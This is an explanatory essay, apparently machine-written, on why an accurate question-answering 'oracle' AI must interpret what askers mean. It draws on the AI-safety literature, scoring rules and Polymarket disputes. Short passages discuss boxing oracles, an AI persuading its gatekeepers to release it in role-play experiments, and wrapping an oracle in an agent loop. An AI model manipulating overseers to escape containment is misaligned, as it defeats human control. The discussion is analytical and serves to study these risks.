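# Interpreting questions as people mean them: what an accurate oracle AI has to know about human meaning

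## Question-answering AI and the idea that accuracy needs no values

An oracle, in writing on artificial intelligence, is an AI system whose only intended action on the world is to answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI* (2024), an entry in the wiki of a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were thinking of systems more intelligent than any person, but narrow oracles are old: a pocket calculator answers questions in arithmetic and does nothing else. Today's chat assistants are question-answerers too, and their developers train them partly on human judgements of their answers. (Many of the same models also act through software tools, which takes them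 outside the definition.)

An AI system that acts in the world may do great damage unless its aims fit with human values, which nobody has managed to write down. An oracle, which only answers questions, seems to avoid this problem because it only has to be accurate. The objection is that an answer can't be called accurate until somebody settles what the asker meant, which depends on facts about human purposes.

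### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AI systems by how much they do without being asked. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes Bostrom's three main types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously to pursue aims that may be very long-term.

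A health minister could, for example, ask an oracle which measures would cut malaria deaths fastest in one district, and the oracle would answer in text. The minister could instead order a genie to cut those deaths, and the genie would do it and then stop. A sovereign with a standing mandate to improve human health would act without an order, and might work on malaria in that district or on something else.

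On Bostrom's account, as Grace summarises it, each type of AI could more or less emulate the others. For example, a minister who asks an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follows them would get about the same result as she would from a genie. The types differ mainly in how people might keep control of them. An oracle is the easiest to box, meaning to physically isolate from the outside world, because it only has to send out answers. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, instead classifies oracles as a subtype of genies, designed only to answer questions safely.

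Bostrom also wants a genie to follow the user's intentions rather than her exact words, because a command carried out literally can end badly, as wishes often do in fairy tales. It is less obvious that an oracle needs to interpret questions as the user intends them, presumably because misreading a question seems to lead to nothing worse than a useless reply.

### Why opposed groups might want the same oracle

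The best-known argument that an oracle needs few values comes from Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Armstrong claims that a safe oracle is easier to get than a safe autonomous AI, but he does not think oracles are safe. A clever one might talk its keepers into releasing it, or people might come to depend on it so heavily that nobody dared switch it off. He cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played the boxed AI and persuaded his human gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts.

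Armstrong lists groups with incompatible agendas, among them libertarians, communists, Kantians, utilitarians, religious groups and neo-Nazis. If each group set out to build an autonomous AI that it regarded as safe, it would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the machines would all differ. If each group set out to build a safe oracle, he says, they would all want the same thing, an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. By this argument, even a difference in values as large as that between Hitler and Gandhi would not affect the design of a safe oracle.

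Armstrong then uses agreement between groups to compare the difficulty of specifying an oracle and a safe autonomous AI. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If V is the values of one group and K(V) is their complexity, a safe autonomous AI for that group needs a specification that contains most of V, and K(V) is large because human values take a lot of describing. If every group would sign the same specification for an oracle, that specification can't contain anything peculiar to one group, so a large part of K(V) isn't needed. Armstrong concludes that the autonomous AI is harder by "many orders of magnitude", though he adds that readers can accept the general point without taking the calculation too literally.

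This is a good argument about disputed values, but it leaves open how long a program it would take to describe what the groups share. Hitler and Gandhi had many ordinary concepts in common, about people, objects, and what one person wants when he asks another a question, and even concepts that people agree on can take a very long program to describe. Whether Armstrong's claim holds depends on how much of that shared material an oracle needs.

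Some readers disputed this point in Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, the LessWrong post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* (2011). In it, Hitler and Gandhi state the oracle's whole specification in unison: "Stay inside the box and answer questions accurately". The readers doubted that the two would agree even on this, since Gandhi would want the oracle to refuse questions about how to kill people. The reply was that each man would want the other's oracle to refuse certain questions, but both would want much the same from their own.

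Other readers challenged the last word of the specification. One imagined asking an oracle how to reduce future human deaths the most, and receiving a DNA sequence with advice to insert it into one's own genes. Someone else observed that any method that stops new births and quickly kills everyone alive would satisfy the request, because people who are never born never die. Another imagined a paperclip manufacturer who asks how to make paperclips. The oracle shows him designs for a machine that would turn everything into paperclips. When he asks for a way he would be willing to use, it shows him an innocuous-looking version of the same machine.

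These imagined replies are more or less jokes, and they don't show how a real system would behave. But each could contain no false statement and still go wrong, because the question as worded differs from the question the asker had in mind. One commenter concluded that an oracle may just shift the difficulty to the person phrasing the question, who then faces much the same task as someone trying to get an AI to do what he wants. Armstrong partly agreed, replying that accuracy, or more precisely being "informatively mostly accurate", is a challenge.

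### A planner modelled on Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar idea in a different way. In a May 2011 phone call, he questioned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, about the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the call and the six weeks of emails that followed it.

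Karnofsky argued that if engineers can build a computer that calculates what the world will look like after different possible actions, they can build it to report the results and leave the acting to people. Tallinn saw two dangers in this. Someone could connect the system to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and carried out the answer. His example was a program that queries the system for the best data packets to send over the internet in order to strip the atmosphere of oxygen. A user trying to take over the world with the system's help might also destroy the world by accident, through a bug in the master program or an ambiguity in the questions.

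Karnofsky thought the worry about ambiguity applied to systems that bring about outcomes. The system he proposed would work like Google Maps. The traveller types in a destination, and the software returns a route and tools for examining it but does not drive the car. A traveller who dislikes the route can add a constraint or correct the destination and get another.

On 18 May he wrote the idea out as a short program. In slightly plainer notation it runs:

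```
utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())

for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
    utility = utility_function(outcome)
    if utility > leading_utility:
        leading_utility = utility
        leading_action = action

report(leading_action)
```

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that somebody prefers. The program builds one from the user's request. It then predicts what each possible action would lead to, scores the predictions and selects the action with the highest score. It displays that action broken into parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions. Formally, the program reports the action *a* in A that maximizes U_q(P(*a*, D)), where q is the request, U_q is the utility function built from it, A is the set of possible actions, D is the data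 and P is the prediction function.

Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` would have to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn also named `prediction_function`. For the next month they argued about whether a predictor that strong would have side effects and whether somebody would use it to write a more dangerous program, but neither returned to the top line of the code.

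Karnofsky describes that line as "just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants". Every later step in the program depends on U_q. If the program's predictions are perfect but U_q is slightly wrong, it will report, without making any factual error, the best way to get something the user did not ask for.

The word "just" is partly justified, because people work out what others want all day long without superhuman ability, and the user can look at the output and try again. But "human-quality" is only a standard of performance, and people meet it by drawing on a lifetime's knowledge of what others usually want. Google Maps doesn't need that knowledge because its engineers supplied the relevant part in advance. They assumed that someone who enters two addresses wants a quick route on roads open to traffic. Being able to correct the software helps the traveller because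 she can see on the map that the route goes the wrong way. She might not be able to see a similar flaw in a plan for curing a disease.

A year later, Karnofsky refined the proposal in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), which separates his tool from two kinds of oracle: an unfriendly AI that people hold in a box by force, and an AI with a utility function so carefully designed that it "wishes" to answer helpfully. He thinks building that utility function would probably be as hard as building a "Friendly" AI, the Singularity Institute's term for one that is reliably good for humanity. His tool scores the possibilities and shows its conclusions, and it has no wishes of any kind.

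He was avoiding an older objection. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) had asked whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers according to all the values its users hold, so that it could warn them. Yudkowsky also argued, in a passage that Grace quotes, that answering questions depends on goals even when it seems not to. Someone who asks the time and hears "7:30" notices no goal in the exchange, but the answer depended on a willingness to reply, a brain shaped to make replying possible, and a watch that somebody had bought for the purpose. An AI likewise needs goals to decide how to think. LessWrong's entry extends this argument, saying that a powerful system can affect the world deeply even through a text channel, so an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. The oracle's builders would therefore need a full specification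 of human values.

Karnofsky's tool may well avoid that objection, but it still needs U_q. Even a system that wants nothing has to score possibilities against some standard, and his program gets that standard by interpreting what the user said. The problem of interpretation would remain even if every worry about machines scheming or escaping were unfounded.

### Four steps from a question to an answer

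The role of values is easy to see in planning questions, because the program has to rank outcomes, but it is harder to see in plain factual questions. Suppose someone walks into an office kitchen at nine in the morning and asks, "Is there any coffee left?"

The literal reading of a question is what its words mean by the rules of the language alone. The intended reading is what the asker wanted to find out by using those words in that situation. If someone asks "Is there any coffee left?" at nine in the morning, the literal reading is whether any coffee remains, in any form or amount, while the intended reading is almost certainly whether the pot holds enough drinkable coffee for a cup. If the pot is empty but there is a bag of beans in the cupboard, "yes" is right on the literal reading and wrong on the intended one. An accuracy measure, the rule for scoring whether an oracle's answer is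 right, has to use one reading or the other.

The oracle also has to connect the question to its world model, the internal representation it uses to predict what happens. That model is built from an ontology, which is a set of things, properties and relations. The asker's ontology includes pots, cups and coffee, while a machine's might have temperatures and the concentrations of several hundred compounds. Such a machine could predict the state of the kitchen better than any person and still have no single item in its model that corresponds to coffee.

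Armstrong runs into the same difficulty with the other half of his specification, which requires the oracle to stay in the box. To write that as a rule, he says, programmers must specify an ontology that the oracle understands in the same way they do. They must even define "the oracle", which presumably covers the physical machine, any copy of its code, even one with slight changes, and any other code that behaves in the same way.

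An oracle has four things to do between receiving a question and answering it. First, it has to read the words, working out that "any coffee left" means a cupful in this pot now. Second, it has to match the concepts, finding which states of its world model count as coffee and which count as drinkable. We can call these two steps together the interpretation map, the function that takes a question in human language to a proposition in the oracle's world model.

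The oracle then has to report what its world model contains, and it won't necessarily do so. Suppose someone has rinsed the coffee pot and left an inch of brown water in it. A person glancing at it from the doorway would believe there was coffee. If people like that grade the oracle's answers, they will mark "yes" as correct, even when the oracle's own world model correctly represents the liquid as water.

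Last, the oracle has to choose among true answers. It could say "No", say "No, but there is a fresh pot on the second floor", or give a complete chemical analysis of the brown water. All three are true, but only the second helps the asker get a cup of coffee.

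## Why an answer cannot be scored until the question is interpreted

A grader who marks "No, but there is a fresh pot on the second floor" as correct has already decided that the asker meant the pot in this kitchen. A grader who thought he meant the whole building would mark the "no" as wrong, even if the two graders agreed completely about where the coffee was. The argument behind this example has three premises and a conclusion:

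1. An accuracy measure scores an answer by comparing it with a fact.
2. A question in words picks out a fact only through an interpretation map.
3. The words alone do not supply that map.
4. Therefore, whoever defines an accuracy measure for such questions has already chosen an interpretation map.

Let *q* be the question, a string of words, and let *r* be the probability that the oracle gives to "yes". The interpretation map *I* turns *q* into a proposition, and *T* gives a proposition the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An accuracy measure then has the form *s*(*r*, *T*(*I*(*q*))), where *s* compares the oracle's report with the truth. We cannot compute *T*(*q*) directly, because a string of words has no truth value until it is interpreted.

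The *I* in this formula is the map used by whoever writes the answer key. The oracle has its own map, and even a perfectly informed oracle will score well reliably only if both maps lead from the question to the same fact.

Some accuracy measures involve no words. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* expected engineers to build a forecasting oracle first, a machine that takes in past sense data and predicts what it will sense next. Its builders could compare each predicted camera image with the real one, pixel by pixel, without interpreting a question, so the argument doesn't apply to such a machine. But the same reader added that asking it an ordinary question would be far from trivial. A health minister who wants to know about malaria would have to work out the answer from the predicted images herself.

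Premise 3 holds even for a question like "What is the capital of France?" The question seems to need no interpreting because nearly everyone who hears it would use the same map, but the asker could be writing about 1942, when the French government sat in Vichy. Having the oracle take every question literally is also a choice of map, and a bad one for the man who wants coffee. It would still leave some questions unsettled, since the rules of English don't determine how many bacteria a clean lake may contain.

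How hard it is to specify the map from questions to their meanings, and how much that map has to contain, depends on the questions people want to ask. Some questions are easy to map. For example, "Can White force checkmate in three moves?" has an exact meaning in the rules of chess, and a programmer could define it in an afternoon.

### Informative accuracy and a list of atoms

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom ran into this problem in their 2012 paper on oracles. They argue that people want "informative accuracy" from an oracle rather than strict truth. In their example, an oracle might answer a question about an election with a list of atoms.

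A complete physical description of the country on the day after the vote could be perfectly true. It would include the ballots, the tally sheets and the announcement, so in principle it would settle who had won. But a ballot paper weighing a few grams contains more than 10²³ atoms, and nobody could find the winner's name in such a description. Requiring strict truth can also rule out good answers. If an oracle says that a candidate will win by four points and she wins by 3.97, the answer is strictly false but would satisfy almost anyone who asked.

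Informative accuracy is therefore less strict than truth about small numerical errors, such as one in the second decimal place, but much stricter about whether the asker learns what she wanted to know. To score an answer for it, a grader needs to know not only about the election but also what the asker was trying to find out and what she would understand from the reply. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that defining the accuracy measure is an AI-complete problem.

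Researchers call a problem AI-complete, by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation, if solving it would take a machine with the general intelligence of a person. If interpreting questions is AI-complete, a programmer can't first write the accuracy measure as a short, simple piece of code and then build a clever oracle to satisfy it, because the measure itself would have to be about as intelligent as a person.

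This is less discouraging than it was in 2012. Anyone planning a powerful oracle already expects to have a very capable machine, and today's chat assistants interpret most everyday questions well enough that users seldom notice them doing it. But an oracle can't be scored on its own interpretations, because it could interpret every question as "Does two plus two equal four?", answer "yes" with certainty and always get a perfect score. Something outside the oracle has to decide what each question means. A separate AI system could do this, but its builders would then have to check its interpretations against what people had meant.

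### "The way the programmers meant them"

Yudkowsky had made a related point in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), where he imagines someone who proposes giving an AI the goal of affecting the outside world only through its answers. Yudkowsky replies that a spinning hard drive moves things outside the computer, if only by the width of a neutron. His opponent objects that such small effects don't count. But physics has no line between effects that count and effects that don't. The opponent drew that line himself, presumably by thinking about what people care about.

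Yudkowsky argues that the rest of the proposed goal has the same flaw. The oracle is supposed to answer questions "the way the programmers meant them", and this "isn't a natural category". A natural category, roughly, is one that a mind would arrive at just by trying to predict the world, as chemists arrived at the elements. A full physical description of a programmer at her keyboard would contain nothing labelled as the question she meant. Yudkowsky says that giving a machine this goal is a large problem in Friendly AI, the field that the oracle's supporters had hoped to avoid, though he doesn't say that an oracle is impossible. He writes that in clever proposals of this sort, the original problem tends to reappear, "concealed in Step 2 of the proposal". In Armstrong's specification for an oracle, the problem is concealed in the word "accurately".

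Yudkowsky also offers an extreme case, an oracle that can take a question in plain English asking how to program an AI so that it never does wrong. He says such an oracle must be "FAI-complete", which means, by analogy with AI-complete, that building it would require solving the whole problem of Friendly AI. Nobody could write the answer key for that question without knowing the right thing to do in every situation the AI might face. But this shows only that some questions require all of ethics, and a question about coffee requires much less.

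The claim about natural categories looks weaker now than it did in 2008. Yudkowsky was thinking of a superintelligence that divides up the world in its own way. A language model learns from human writing, and knowing what people mean helps it predict what they will write next. If a man asks whether there is any coffee left and someone tells him "Yes, there are beans in the cupboard", his next remark will probably be a complaint. So the intended reading may be quite a natural category for a machine that predicts human conversation. Its developers would still have to decide to score its answers on that reading.

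### Scoring rules and the lake

Forecasters have good mathematical methods for scoring probabilities, called proper scoring rules, but these cannot replace interpreting the question. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes.

The simplest example is squared error. If the forecaster reports a probability *r* for "yes", her penalty is (1 − *r*)² when the answer is yes and *r*² when it is no. Suppose she really believes that the probability is *b*. Her expected penalty is then

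*b*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *b*)*r*² = (*r* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

Only the term (*r* − *b*)² depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when *r* = *b*, so she can't gain by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes 0.95, her expected penalty is 0.0475 for reporting 0.95, 0.05 for reporting 1, and 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

Suppose someone asks an oracle "Is the lake clean?" The water has fewer bacteria than the legal limit for swimming, but plastic bottles and an oily film cover the shallows. One grader takes "clean" to mean below the bacterial limit and enters "true" in the answer key. Another takes it to mean free of visible pollution and enters "false". The oracle reports a probability of 0.95 that the lake is clean.

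| What "clean" means in the key | Entry in the key | Penalty for a report of 0.95 | Penalty for a report of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria below the limit | True (1) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| No visible pollution | False (0) | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

One grader penalizes the same report about the same lake 361 times as heavily as the other. Switching to a different proper rule doesn't remove the disagreement. Under the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, the penalties are about 0.05 and 3.00. Each rule gives the oracle a reason to be honest about whichever proposition the key contains, but it takes the key as given, so the graders can't use it to decide which proposition belongs there.

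Which grader is right depends on why the person asked. A swimmer probably wants to know about the bacteria, while someone choosing a place for wedding photos wants to know about the bottles.

Things get worse if the oracle doesn't know which key it will face. Say that it gives a probability of 0.95 to the bacteria being below the limit and 0.02 to there being no visible pollution, and it expects the bacteria key with probability 0.7. The report that minimizes its expected penalty is

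0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.671.

The oracle is nearly sure of both facts, and most of its doubt is about the grader. Someone who reads "67% likely to be clean" will instead think that it has moderate doubts about the lake. The scoring rule is still working as designed, since 0.671 is the oracle's honest probability that the key is marked "true", but that isn't the probability of anything the asker wanted to know.

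### A $242 million question about a suit

In prediction markets, money depends on this kind of arithmetic. On Polymarket, a website where people bet cryptocurrency on yes-or-no questions, a share in the right answer pays a dollar, so people read a price of 30 cents as a forecast of about 30%. On 22 May 2025 the site opened a market on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, was well known for his military-style clothes. In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. A Polymarket account run by members of the community posted that he had worn a suit. More than $160 million then depended on whether he had, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

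The market's rules covered several ways it could go wrong, but they did not define "suit". Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, a copy of those rules on another website, says that for a "yes", someone had to photograph or film Zelenskyy in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, Eastern Time, and release the pictures within the same period. Pictures that came from AI or video editing didn't count. The deciding source would be "a consensus of credible reporting".

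Polymarket leaves its disputes to an outside service called UMA, where holders of a digital token vote on the result. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, a community handbook, lists three votes on the suit. In the first two, 92.74% and 93.76% of the voting power went to "No Suit Yet". In the last, 93.25% went to "No Suit", and the market closed at "no" on 8 July. Only 0.02% of the voting power in the last vote went to "Unknown / 50-50", presumably the option for a question without a clear answer.

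The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* tells the story differently, saying that the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July and flipped after the disputes. The handbook's tallies contain no vote that "yes" won, so The Defiant was perhaps counting a proposed result as a final one. The two accounts agree on the outcome and on a total trading volume of $242 million. (Volume counts every trade, so the losers lost less than this.)

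UMA's voters could have reached 93% agreement even if the answer was not obvious. They had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, which gave them a precedent to follow. They also had a financial reason to agree. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2026, explains that UMA fines those who vote with the minority. UMA says that this pushes voters towards the correct outcome. However, a token holder who thinks the jacket was a suit, but expects most of the others to vote "no", does best by voting "no" too, because his vote is scored by whether it matches the majority's.

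Traders were in much the same position. The Defiant reports that more than 57% of the volume came in the last six days, after the market should have closed. Those trades, worth about $138 million, took place when Zelenskyy could no longer change the result, because the period for new photographs was over. Whatever these traders thought of the jacket, they were betting on how the token holders would interpret a word. A price at that stage is like the oracle's 0.671, a forecast of which answer the key will contain.

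Many of the losers blamed manipulation by "whales", people who hold a lot of tokens. The Journal's analysis found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes, and that in nearly one dispute in five over the past year at least one voter had money on the result. But a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and The Defiant found no proof of it in the suit case. Even honest voters would still have had to decide what counts as a suit.

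Knowing what the question was for doesn't settle whether Zelenskyy wore a suit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* traces the market's background to his visit to the Oval Office in February 2025, when a reporter asked him why he wasn't wearing a suit. He replied that he would wear one after the war, using a Ukrainian word, *kostyum*, that also covers uniforms and coordinated outfits. Someone who remembered that exchange would probably take the market to be about whether he would give up his wartime look for ordinary business dress. That reading is reasonable, but the clothes were meant to combine military and business dress. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes Vanessa Friedman, the chief fashion critic of the New York Times, who wrote that the purpose of the jacket's collection was "to combine some of the semiology of the battlefield" with that of the suit.

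Other large disputes have been about the meaning of ordinary words. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's American platform would go "live" before the end of the year. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as "live". In 2026 a man in British Columbia bet $567 that there would be no ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, a Lebanese militant group. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. In the UMA vote, 87% of the tokens cast supported the view that the truce covered Hezbollah, so he lost.

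The same thing happened on a larger scale with a market on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported in mid-June that the two countries had reached an interim agreement that might not meet the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. The memorandum committed them to negotiate for 60 days towards a final agreement, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт*. Traders who had bet "no" argued that this made the document temporary by its own terms, and that the official signing on 17 June came two days after the deadline of one of the main markets. The market still closed at "yes", with nearly $480 million in bets. The traders disagreed about what "permanent" and "signed" meant, and they needed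 no secret information about the memorandum to do so.

Some bad rulings are mistakes about the facts. Tim Craig of DL News, a site that covers cryptocurrency, describes a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, which resolved to "yes" although the two countries had no official agreement. More facts or more careful judges would have fixed that ruling, but not the one about the suit. Traders have coined the word "rulescuck", which *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, defines as someone who loses an otherwise prescient bet on a technicality in the rules. Such a person predicted events correctly but gets the same score as someone who was wrong, like the oracle that reported 0.95 and was graded by someone who cared about bottles.

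These cases are unusual. A Polymarket spokeswoman told the Journal that only 0.2% of the site's contracts go to a UMA vote. So people can usually agree on a map in advance if they write the rules with care, and Polymarket issues "clarifications" when it sees a dispute coming. But prediction markets are a favourable case, because their questions have deadlines, named sources and paragraphs of small print, which people rarely supply when they ask a machine a question. Even so, by the time of the Journal's report, traders had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

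### Tests that leave out the disputed questions

An easier solution for people who write tests of AI systems' factual accuracy is to leave such questions out. OpenAI did this with SimpleQA, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces as a set of short, fact-seeking questions. The questions are hard because their writers collected them adversarially against the answers of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and they are easy to grade because each has "only a single, indisputable answer".

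The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and not attempt those it wasn't confident it knew. Wei and colleagues describe this as a test of whether models "know what they know", and their screening makes sense for that purpose. If a model gives the wrong date for a treaty, they want to attribute the error to its knowledge without arguing about whether a treaty begins when the parties sign it or when they ratify it.

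But this screening happens before anyone measures accuracy. "Is the lake clean?" and "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit?" would be excluded as worded. The test score therefore measures a model's accuracy only on questions with one undisputed reading, and people also ask questions whose reading is disputed. Suppose 80% of users' questions have one undisputed reading, and an oracle answers 95% of those correctly. Its accuracy on all their questions could then be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how it handles the other 20%, which the test leaves out.

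A test writer who wanted to keep the question about the lake could rewrite it as "Did the water sample from the north jetty on 3 June contain fewer bacteria than the legal limit for swimming?" That question has a single answer, which a laboratory report would settle. But to write it, she must already have decided that the person asking wanted to swim.

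## From the words asked to the question meant

The person who asked whether the lake was clean didn't mention bacteria, the north jetty or 3 June. People leave such details out of nearly every question because they expect the listener to fill them in, so an oracle has to fill them in too.

### Where the literal reading falls short

The simplest problem is a word with more than one sense. Al-Harbi, Jusoh and Norwawi (2017), in *Lexical Disambiguation in Natural Language Questions (NLQs)*, compare a question about depositing money in a bank with one about who is sitting on the bank of a river. In these questions, the nearby words largely show which sense is meant. In the system they propose, the word "money" cuts six senses of "bank" down to four, which still include a container and the funds of a gambling house. The system then uses a map of how things relate at a university to identify the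 financial institution. But in "Where is the nearest bank?" no other word shows which sense is meant, so an oracle has to consider the asker's situation. Someone in a shopping street probably needs cash, while someone in a leaking canoe probably wants the riverbank.

Grammar can also leave two readings open. "Has someone checked every room?" can ask whether one person has checked all the rooms, or whether each room has been checked, perhaps by different people. Linguists call this scope ambiguity. If five people have checked one room each in a five-room house, the answer is "no" on the first reading and "yes" on the second. Those five checks would satisfy a manager who only wants the windows shut, but not one who needs a single signature for the whole building.

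Some questions don't make clear which person, thing, time or place they refer to. Su and Cardie (2026) give two examples in *Knowing but Not Showing*. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, and "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and Britain.

A teacher who asks "Is everyone here?" on a school bus means the pupils on the trip, and perhaps the other teachers, but not the parents who waved them off. Taken literally, "everyone" would cover all eight billion people on Earth, so the answer would always be a useless "no". The teacher has left unstated the question's domain, the set of people or things it is about.

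A question can also leave the standard of precision unstated. If a table measures 1.98 metres, the answer to "Is this table two metres long?" is "yes" for someone who wants to seat eight people, and "no" for a joiner who needs it to touch both walls of an alcove.

Some questions take something false for granted. The traditional example is "Have you stopped beating your wife?", put to a man who has never hit her. "Yes" suggests that he used to beat her, and "no" suggests that he still does. A logician could defend "no" as strictly true, since a man can't stop what he never started, but it would still mislead nearly everyone. The question presupposes that he has beaten her, so a test that accepts only "yes" or "no" has no good answer to mark as correct. A sensible reply rejects the presupposition. When the mistake is harmless, it is often better to answer the corrected question. If someone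 asks who was at Tuesday's meeting and the meeting took place on Wednesday, she most likely wants the names anyway.

*An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions* (Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as incomplete if an imaginary oracle that knows everything would give no answer, and as ambiguous if it would give several. In the paper's example, a person tells a machine that one child is 4 feet tall and that another child's height is the square root of the first child's. The machine calculates that the second child is "+2 or −2" feet tall, and the person has to point out that heights are positive. An all-knowing oracle would already know this and answer only 2, so the question isn't ambiguous by this definition, even though the machine gave two answers.

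To narrow two answers to one, the oracle needed to know something about children but nothing about human values, and many ambiguities are like this. But the definition doesn't explain how the oracle interprets questions. The oracle answers 2 because it has already ruled out the reading on which a child might be −2 feet tall. An oracle with all the facts but a different interpretation map would find different questions ambiguous.

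### How hearers infer what a speaker means

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people get from what a sentence means to what a speaker means by it. He assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to. They give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more, say only what they have reason to believe, stay relevant, and try to be clear. If a speaker seems to break one of these rules, the hearer assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a meaning that fits that assumption. Grice called a conclusion reached this way a conversational implicature.

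In one of his examples, a man standing by a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or that it sells petrol. But his remark would be irrelevant if he thought the garage was closed, so the driver can infer that he thinks it is probably open.

Grice wrote mostly about statements, but the same reasoning works for questions. Suppose a man comes into the office kitchen with an empty mug and asks a colleague, "Is there any coffee left?" The colleague could reason like this:

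1. Taken literally, he is asking whether the kitchen contains coffee in any form.
2. Knowing that wouldn't help him much, since he can't drink beans.
3. He has no reason to ask a useless question.
4. He can see that I have noticed the mug, so he can expect me to work out that he wants a cup of coffee now.
5. So he is asking whether the pot has enough for a cup.

Nobody goes through these steps consciously, but they show what the inference depends on. Steps 2 and 3 use the man's purpose as a premise, and step 4 uses a belief about what he expects the other person to know. If he had asked, "Is there any coffee left? I'm doing the shopping order," the beans in the cupboard would count and the half-full pot would hardly matter.

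Step 4 could cause special trouble for an oracle. People leave out what they think the hearer can supply, and they learned from talking to other people how to judge this. A machine that knew the chemistry of coffee perfectly but had little idea what the man took for granted would probably do worse than a new trainee. Language models, which learn from human writing, should have less trouble with this.

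### Questions as sets of possible answers

Grice's account explains how a hearer chooses between readings, but it doesn't define what a reading of a question is. To understand a statement is, roughly, to know in which circumstances it would be true. Questions aren't true or false, and the philosopher Charles Hamblin suggested that to understand one is to know what would count as an answer to it. On his approach, the meaning of "Who was at the meeting?" is a set of propositions, one for each person: that Ann was at the meeting, that Ben was at the meeting, and so on.

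In the 1980s Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed a stricter version, in which the set contains only complete answers. Two possible worlds belong together if exactly the same people were at the meeting in both. This sorts all possible worlds into groups that don't overlap, called the cells of a partition. If only Ann and Ben could have come, there are four cells: both came, only Ann, only Ben, and neither. With ten possible guests there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

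A complete answer picks out one cell. "Ann was there" is only a partial answer, since it leaves open whether Ben was there too. The partition is convenient for writing an answer key, because exactly one cell is true in any possible world. The interpretation map takes a "who" question to one of these partitions instead of a single proposition.

Groenendijk and Stokhof also ranked answers. One answer is better than another if it rules out more cells, or if it rules out the same cells but says less. The lecture slides *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2* illustrate the second condition with the question "Is Sam happy at his new job?" The reply "Yes, and he hasn't been to jail yet" settles the question as completely as "Yes", but adds something nobody asked about.

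The trouble with this theory is that a complete answer is often more than anyone wants. A complete answer to "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" would have to list every place that sells one, but a traveller who asks this in the street will be satisfied with "At the station".

### The asker's decision fixes the question

van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, proposes that people ask questions because they have to decide something, and that the decision determines what the question means. (The same linguist now usually spells his name van Rooij.) He borrows the standard model of a decision, which has three parts: the probabilities *P* that the asker gives to different possible worlds, the actions *A* that she is considering, and her utility function, written *U*(*a*, *w*) for the result of action *a* in world *w*. The expected utility of an action *a* is

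EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*), summed over the possible worlds *w*.

The value of an answer *C* is then the expected utility of her best action after she learns *C*, minus the expected utility of her best action before.

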